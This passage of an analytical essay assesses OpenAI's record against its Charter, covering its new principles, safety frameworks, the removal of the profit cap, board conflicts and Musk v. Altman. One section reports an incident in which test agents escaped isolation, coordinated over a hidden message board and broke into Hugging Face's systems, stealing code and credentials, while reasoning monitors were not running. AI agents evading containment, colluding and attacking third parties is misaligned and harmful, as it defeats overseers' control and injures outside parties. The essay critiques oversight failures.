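| Releasing models | No policy | Iterative deployment |
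| Changing the principles | Not mentioned | Will be open about when, how and why |

*Their principles*, a critical essay on the new document, correctly counts 12 mentions of AGI in the Charter and two in its successor. It also calls the Charter's promise to stand aside "gone". The promise is absent from the new document, which OpenAI now prefers to cite, as it did in its June policy agenda. But the Charter is still online with the promise in it.

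Altman doesn't mention the Charter, so readers can't tell whether the new principles replace it or add to it. If they replace it, OpenAI should have explained why it dropped its most distinctive promise, because Altman also commits to being "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change".

The passage about working with other AGI efforts is the closest to a substitute. In one way it goes further than the Charter, because Altman expects periods when OpenAI will hold back its own work until it has solved a problem, whoever is in the lead. But this is only a prediction. It doesn't commit OpenAI to anything, and OpenAI would remain a competitor.

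Iterative deployment also makes the old promise harder to apply. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once prepared for a single AGI moment, and held back its 2019 model GPT-2 for that reason. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one step in a sequence of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. That is a reasonable view of how the technology has developed, but if AGI has no clear arrival, nobody can easily say when a rival has come close to it.

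### The warnings before the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They copied private code and stole credentials. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems.

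What matters most for the Charter is how many chances OpenAI had to stop this. Not For Private Gain traces them, largely from OpenAI's own later disclosures:

- The agents began using an improvised message board on 12 May. An OpenAI team noticed it that month but didn't understand what it meant.
- On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required".
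- On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the cybersecurity tests three days later.
- After the attack, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had announced the break-in and reported it to the police.

OpenAI had tools that read its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it admitted that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". It also called the episode a possible "warning shot" for loss of control.

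The race may not be the only cause of all this. The quick return to testing after the crash looks like haste, but the missed signals in May and June could also come from ordinary carelessness or from confusion about something new. Anthropic and Meta had escapes too, although Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's the most serious. The incident does show that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate for models it was already running. David Robinson, whose resignation the previous section described, thought the company's whole method made such failures certain.

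OpenAI also hasn't said whether anyone told the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which is overseeing the investigation, about the earlier escapes. If nobody did, the committee's power to halt a release was of little use, because these models did their damage before OpenAI released them. Iterative deployment doesn't help with a model that is still in testing either, because it relies on OpenAI learning from how the public uses the model.

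### Safety rules that came late

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework grades dangerous capabilities as "high" or "critical". OpenAI last revised the framework in April 2025 and said it would review it at least once a year. It also said it would update the framework before any model reached a critical level, so the 2025 version doesn't specify safeguards for such a model.

OpenAI then decided that Astra might have critical capabilities in cybersecurity, and the safeguards were still missing. On 18 August, four weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face incident, it announced that it would adopt new safeguards and revise the framework. *Not For Private Gain* gives it some credit for this but objects that OpenAI was writing the rules while it prepared to launch a model, when the purpose of such a framework is to settle them before anyone is under pressure to release one.

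The coalition is also concerned about a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with European rules and with SB 53, a California law on the safety of advanced AI. OpenAI can face penalties under SB 53 for breaking this framework, but its precautions are weaker than those in the older framework, which are harder to enforce. The older framework requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level, and it covers models that only OpenAI's staff use. The newer one omits the duty to stop and applies mostly to models that OpenAI has released.

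The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has complained about OpenAI under SB 53 twice. In February 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that the company rated a high cybersecurity risk, without the safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work by itself for long periods. It accepted that the wording was ambiguous, but said it was confident that it had complied with the law. The dispute shows that whether a company has followed its own rules can depend on who interprets them. OpenAI could have followed the stricter reading until it had clarified the wording. The group's second complaint came in September, after the Hugging Face incident.

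### What OpenAI has done to slow down

OpenAI has also held back in ways that a company concerned only with winning the race wouldn't. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. But it restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released Astra six days later. In September, after another agent escaped, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, a decision it said came "at a real competitive cost". In October it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

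These decisions are the best evidence in OpenAI's favour, because it gave up time that its rivals could use. But both pauses in training followed an escape, so they show only that OpenAI will stop after something has gone wrong. In the Charter, it hoped to have time for precautions beforehand.

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 that besides making two formal requests for delay, the committee had often held up a release by asking for more information. He said that nobody at the company had pushed back. This suggests that the committee has real influence, though OpenAI hasn't said which releases were delayed, for how long or why.

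OpenAI also ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety, according to *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026). This only delays the pressure to grow that public shareholders would apply, and press reports suggest an offering in 2027.

In the Charter, OpenAI justified staying in front by arguing that advocacy alone wouldn't be enough, and the events of 2026 support this to some extent. When Altman endorses a slowdown, other labs and governments pay attention because OpenAI has some of the most advanced models. If it had dropped out in 2024, it would have had little to offer in talks with Anthropic and Google. But the same argument can excuse almost any speed, since a company can always say it needs its lead to be heard.

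OpenAI has so far delivered less outside scrutiny than Altman offered. On 12 September he pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will send six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, under what it calls "scoped rules of access". OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

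Many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the pledge (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but praises the choice of assessors and points out that OpenAI did this voluntarily. Both points are fair. Four months of limited access is much more than outsiders had before, and Apollo's right to describe what it couldn't see will make it harder for OpenAI to exaggerate the result.

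OpenAI's record on legislation is also mixed. *OpenAI Report Card* says that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with independent audits and shutdown controls. But Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses the company of working to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory audits in Massachusetts and other states. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman says pacing doesn't mean stopping innovation.

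*People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and Brockman published on 30 November, is OpenAI's fullest statement on racing. They write that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. They propose that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and that no lab pass a limit until it has shown that its safeguards are good enough. They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

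Altman and Brockman argue that all labs must share the rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind, whereas in the Charter OpenAI accepted that it might have to fall behind on purpose. They also write that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, so they no longer treat it mainly as a danger. A shared limit could do more for safety than one company's withdrawal, because if only one company withdrew, the others would keep racing. But OpenAI could have kept its 2018 promise without waiting for every other lab to agree, and the new proposal doesn't bind it to anything until they do.

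## Has commercialisation broken the promise of broadly distributed benefits?

Three of the Charter's commitments concern money and power. OpenAI says its "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity (a fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put someone else's interests first). It promises to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders, and to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Critics say OpenAI broke these commitments when it became a more ordinary business, while OpenAI says it needed investors' money to keep its promises.

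The two sides often mean different things by "benefits". The word could mean access to AI products, a share of the wealth they produce, or a say in how OpenAI develops them. OpenAI's best evidence is about access, while its critics are mostly concerned with wealth and control.

### The profit cap and what replaced it

When OpenAI set up its profit-making arm in 2019, it limited how much investors and employees could earn from it. Anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit.

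Suppose an investor put in $10 million under a cap of 100 times the investment, or $1 billion. If the investment returned $600 million, the investor would keep it all, but if it returned $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would get the extra $500 million. The multiple is only an illustration, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed the details of the caps it was using by 2025.

A cap like this gives the public nothing unless the company becomes enormously profitable, but OpenAI thought it might. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, quotes OpenAI's 2019 announcement, which said the company's goal was for "most of the value (monetary or otherwise)" to benefit everyone. The letter also quotes Sam Altman, who said in 2020 that AGI might capture all the future value in the universe, and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to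 have".

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The nonprofit would have become a shareholder that ran charitable projects in areas such as health and education. The coalition's letter, which Fortune reported was signed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argued that no amount of money would serve the nonprofit's purpose better than control of a leading AI company. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, but it still removed the cap. A later comparison by Not For Private Gain shows how much changed:

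| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' profits | Capped | Cap not mentioned | No cap |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9% to 19% | 26%, then worth $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if OpenAI grows enough |
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | A minority shareholder's powers | Appoints the directors and must approve safety and security decisions |
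| AGI, once built | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | Not mentioned | No special rights |

Whether the public lost money depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. If the old caps would have let investors and employees take $1 trillion in total, the nonprofit would have received nothing from the first $1 trillion and everything after that. With 26% of the total, it is better off until the total reaches about $1.35 trillion, and worse off beyond that. At $5 trillion, it would get $1.3 trillion instead of $4 trillion. These figures exclude the nonprofit's 2% and its right to more shares. The new arrangement is better for a charity that wants money soon, but it gives up most of the protection against the outcome that worried Altman in 2020.

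The Foundation's right to more shares might restore some of that protection. It takes effect if the value of the company's shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years, but OpenAI hasn't said how many shares the Foundation would get. The coalition also worries that this right gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution would serve the public better.

### The need for capital

OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, a letter its lawyers sent to California's attorney general in May 2025, explains why it wanted a new structure. OpenAI's founders had expected donations to fund their research. But GPT-3, its 2020 model, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had in 2018. Donors gave the nonprofit $130.5 million in all, according to the coalition's open letter. In 2025 alone, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI and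 Google $75 billion.

OpenAI also said that many potential investors had turned it down because it couldn't offer them ordinary shares, and that those who did invest had done so on condition that it change its structure. It argued that if it fell behind, a few people and companies with no charitable mission might end up controlling AGI. On this argument, raising money from investors helps to prevent the concentration of power that OpenAI warned of in the Charter.

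These figures make a good case for having investors but a weaker one for removing the cap. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, while the cap was in place, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. OpenAI can reply that Google was planning to spend almost six times that in one year. Outsiders can't tell whether investors would have accepted a higher cap instead of none, because OpenAI hasn't published its negotiations with them.

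### How much the Foundation gives away

OpenAI told California that the change could make its nonprofit the best-resourced charitable organisation in history. By September 2026 the Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion. In March the Foundation had said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, which is about 0.5% of the stake. Not For Private Gain points out that a private foundation would have to pay out 5%. For a stake of this size, that would be about $10 billion a year.

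This comparison has several problems. OpenAI describes its nonprofit as a public charity, so the rule for private foundations doesn't apply to it. The $200 billion is also the estimated value of the Foundation's shares in OpenAI. Because OpenAI isn't listed on a stock exchange, the Foundation would have to find private buyers for billions of dollars' worth of shares every year or borrow against them. If it sold shares and the price then rose, it would have less to give later than if it had kept them. Selling would also reduce its voting power as an ordinary shareholder, and that power helps to stop other investors from removing directors.

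But OpenAI can't rely too heavily on the difficulty of selling, because it told California that the new structure would give the nonprofit "more immediate access to capital". Waiting also makes less sense if AGI is near, as Altman believes. The Foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to AI resilience (society's ability to withstand harm from AI), but hasn't said when it will spend the money. At $1 billion a year, that would take 25 years. If spending rises quickly, the sum planned for the first year could still be reasonable, since the Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026.

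The coalition thinks the Foundation has chosen suitable causes and hired good people to run them, but it is less happy about some of the spending. In June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to pay for their membership with company money. If OpenAI's business would otherwise have paid, the Foundation's contribution saved the company money and added nothing for the public.

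### Who sits on the boards

Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also dismiss them. Other shareholders can dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. On paper, the Foundation therefore has strong control over the company.

In practice, nearly the same people run the Foundation and the company. Of the Foundation's 11 directors, all but Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (October 2026). If the company neglected its mission, those nine would have to decide whether to remove themselves from its board.

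The Foundation appointed Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline the attorneys general had set for a second independent member. The campaigners behind the report card suspect he was chosen to improve OpenAI's image after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. He and Kolter know AI safety well enough to ask hard questions, but they can't outvote the other members.

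Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, so he may not have meant to describe all its duties. But his answer fits the coalition's complaint that OpenAI treats the Foundation as a charity attached to a business rather than as the body in charge of it.

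The overlap also matters because AGI is no longer reserved for the Foundation. Altman told Congress in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave Microsoft no rights to them. Under the new structure, OpenAI can sell AGI like any other product, and Microsoft's rights no longer exclude it. The Charter's clause on concentrating power is about how people use AI, so on a strict reading a change of ownership doesn't break it. Still, OpenAI used to have a way to keep AGI off the market if that was best for humanity, and now the Foundation would have to do this through its powers over safety or by replacing directors.

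### Conflicts of interest

In 2019 OpenAI allowed only a minority of its directors to own stakes in the profit-making arm, and only directors without such stakes could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The complaints in 2026 are mostly about directors' and executives' interests in other companies that deal with OpenAI. The report card lists three:

- About two months after the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras. Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all owned shares in it.
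- OpenAI has been in talks to buy power from Helion Energy, a fusion company in which Altman has a stake worth about $1.7 billion.
- Taylor is chief executive of Sierra, which is one of OpenAI's business partners.

Altman has more than $2 billion invested in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. A US House committee is investigating, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look into his dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

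Cerebras may have offered the best chips for the price, so none of this shows that OpenAI made a bad deal. Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI acted "diligently", as it promised, without knowing whether the three shareholders stayed out of the decision and whether anyone independent checked the terms. OpenAI told California in 2025 that it had strengthened its conflict of interest policy, but Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the details.

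OpenAI also added to the problem in July 2026 by appointing David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is a large enough customer to be featured on OpenAI's website. OpenAI could have found directors without such ties, so these appointments are harder to reconcile with its promise to minimise conflicts of interest than are investments Altman may have made long ago.

### The former employees' brief

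Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued the company, Altman and Brockman in 2024, alleging that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. In April 2025 twelve former employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, asked the court to consider a brief supporting his case. They had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024, many of them on safety or policy.

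The former employees argued in their brief that OpenAI had used the nonprofit's control to recruit people who worried about AI. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, some had turned down offers from Google or Anthropic because of that control. The brief also argued that investors in control of the business would want it to race when a rival got ahead, so OpenAI could no longer credibly promise to stop competing. In its letter to California, OpenAI quoted the brief's praise of its 2019 structure as a "fundamental safeguard", although the former employees had offered that praise as a reason to keep the structure.

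One of the twelve, Todor Markov, added a three-page declaration. He wrote that the Charter "had been used as a smoke screen" to attract and keep idealistic staff while doing nothing to restrain OpenAI's growth. His argument starts from the exit agreements that threatened departing employees' equity. Altman said he hadn't known about the threat, but documents with his signature later came to light. Markov concluded that Altman had lied to employees about this and was probably also lying about his commitment to the Charter.

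The first part of this is serious evidence about Altman's honesty, but the second is an inference. Markov doesn't describe OpenAI's leaders ever admitting that they didn't mean what they had written in the Charter. By then he was working for Anthropic, a competitor. But he told Goldman (*12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, 2025) that a large part of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won, so he had a financial reason to stay silent. He said he was acting in the public interest and not for Musk.

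The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to accept the brief. She said it made factual claims and didn't help her with the legal questions she had to decide at that stage. She didn't rule on whether the former employees were right, and no court has tested their account.

### Musk v. Altman

The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk claimed that his donations had created a charitable trust, which required OpenAI to use them for the purpose he gave them for. He said Altman and Brockman had breached that trust and enriched themselves. His lawyers said that after 2019 OpenAI had moved its staff and intellectual property into the business and left the nonprofit as a "shell". Musk wanted up to $150 billion returned to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the for-profit company dismantled.

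OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had given the money without conditions, had supported creating a for-profit arm, and had left after the other founders refused to let him control it. According to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), Altman testified that the founders thought no single person should control AGI. If so, the founders were already trying to prevent the kind of concentrated power the Charter warns about.

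Musk also had a commercial interest in the outcome, since he had launched a rival AI company, xAI, about a year and a half before he sued. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) accused him of trying to take the technological lead "not for humanity but for Elon Musk". His motives are a good reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on his word, but they don't determine whether OpenAI broke its promises.

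On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims. The law gave Musk two or three years to sue, depending on the claim, and his old tweets and emails suggested that he had objected to OpenAI's commercial turn well before that window (The Ringer, 2026). He testified that he realised what was happening only gradually, in three phases, but the jury didn't accept this.

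The verdict form shows that the jury answered only the questions about the time limits, according to The Decoder (2026). The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and the result doesn't show that OpenAI kept its promises or that Musk would have won if he had sued in time. Even a victory for Musk wouldn't have shown that OpenAI had broken the Charter. His claim depended on what the founders told him when he gave the money, and OpenAI published the Charter only in 2018, the year he left its board.

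Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, but it is unclear whether he has filed. The trial had covered only three of his dozens of claims, so his lead lawyer, Steven Molo, expected to ask the judge to let the appeal proceed before she dealt with the rest, Local News Matters reported. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the judge thought Musk might struggle on appeal because the timing was a question of fact and there was plenty of evidence for the jury's finding.

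### Free access to AI

OpenAI's strongest claim to have kept its promise is that anyone can use ChatGPT for free. In May 2025 it told California that more than 500 million people were using ChatGPT. It also pointed to an AI tutor it had built with the education charity Khan Academy, and to a tool that helps blind people understand images. For most people, free access to ChatGPT is probably worth more than the Foundation's grants will be for some time, since $1 billion in grants comes to $2 for each of 500 million users.

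In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) say they want to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". They compare AI to the electricity that reached rural America in the 1920s, which mattered because of what people did with it. They also say that everyone should have an opportunity for "a meaningful share in the prosperity AI creates", and that a few companies shouldn't hold most of the power. So OpenAI's own leaders accept that access to AI isn't enough to distribute its benefits broadly.

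They are less clear about how people would get a share of the wealth or a say in decisions. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies give the US government a 5% stake, which could bring the public some of the wealth. But Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI hasn't ruled out taking the shares it gives from the Foundation's holding. The public would then mostly receive wealth that a charity already held on its behalf. Altman and Pachocki want governments to coordinate through an international organisation that could slow AI down if necessary, but they don't offer users or the public any role in OpenAI's own decisions. OpenAI can also change what it gives away for free whenever it likes.

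Access is a fair reading of "broadly distributed benefits", because OpenAI promised neither money nor votes in the Charter. But providing access doesn't answer the charge about fiduciary duty, which concerns whose interests come first when OpenAI makes a decision. Under the old structure, OpenAI warned investors that its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit. The Foundation's directors still have that duty, but the company's directors now have to put the mission first only on safety and security. Not For Private Gain criticises that requirement for not explicitly covering other decisions where profit and the mission could conflict, such as what OpenAI lobbies for.
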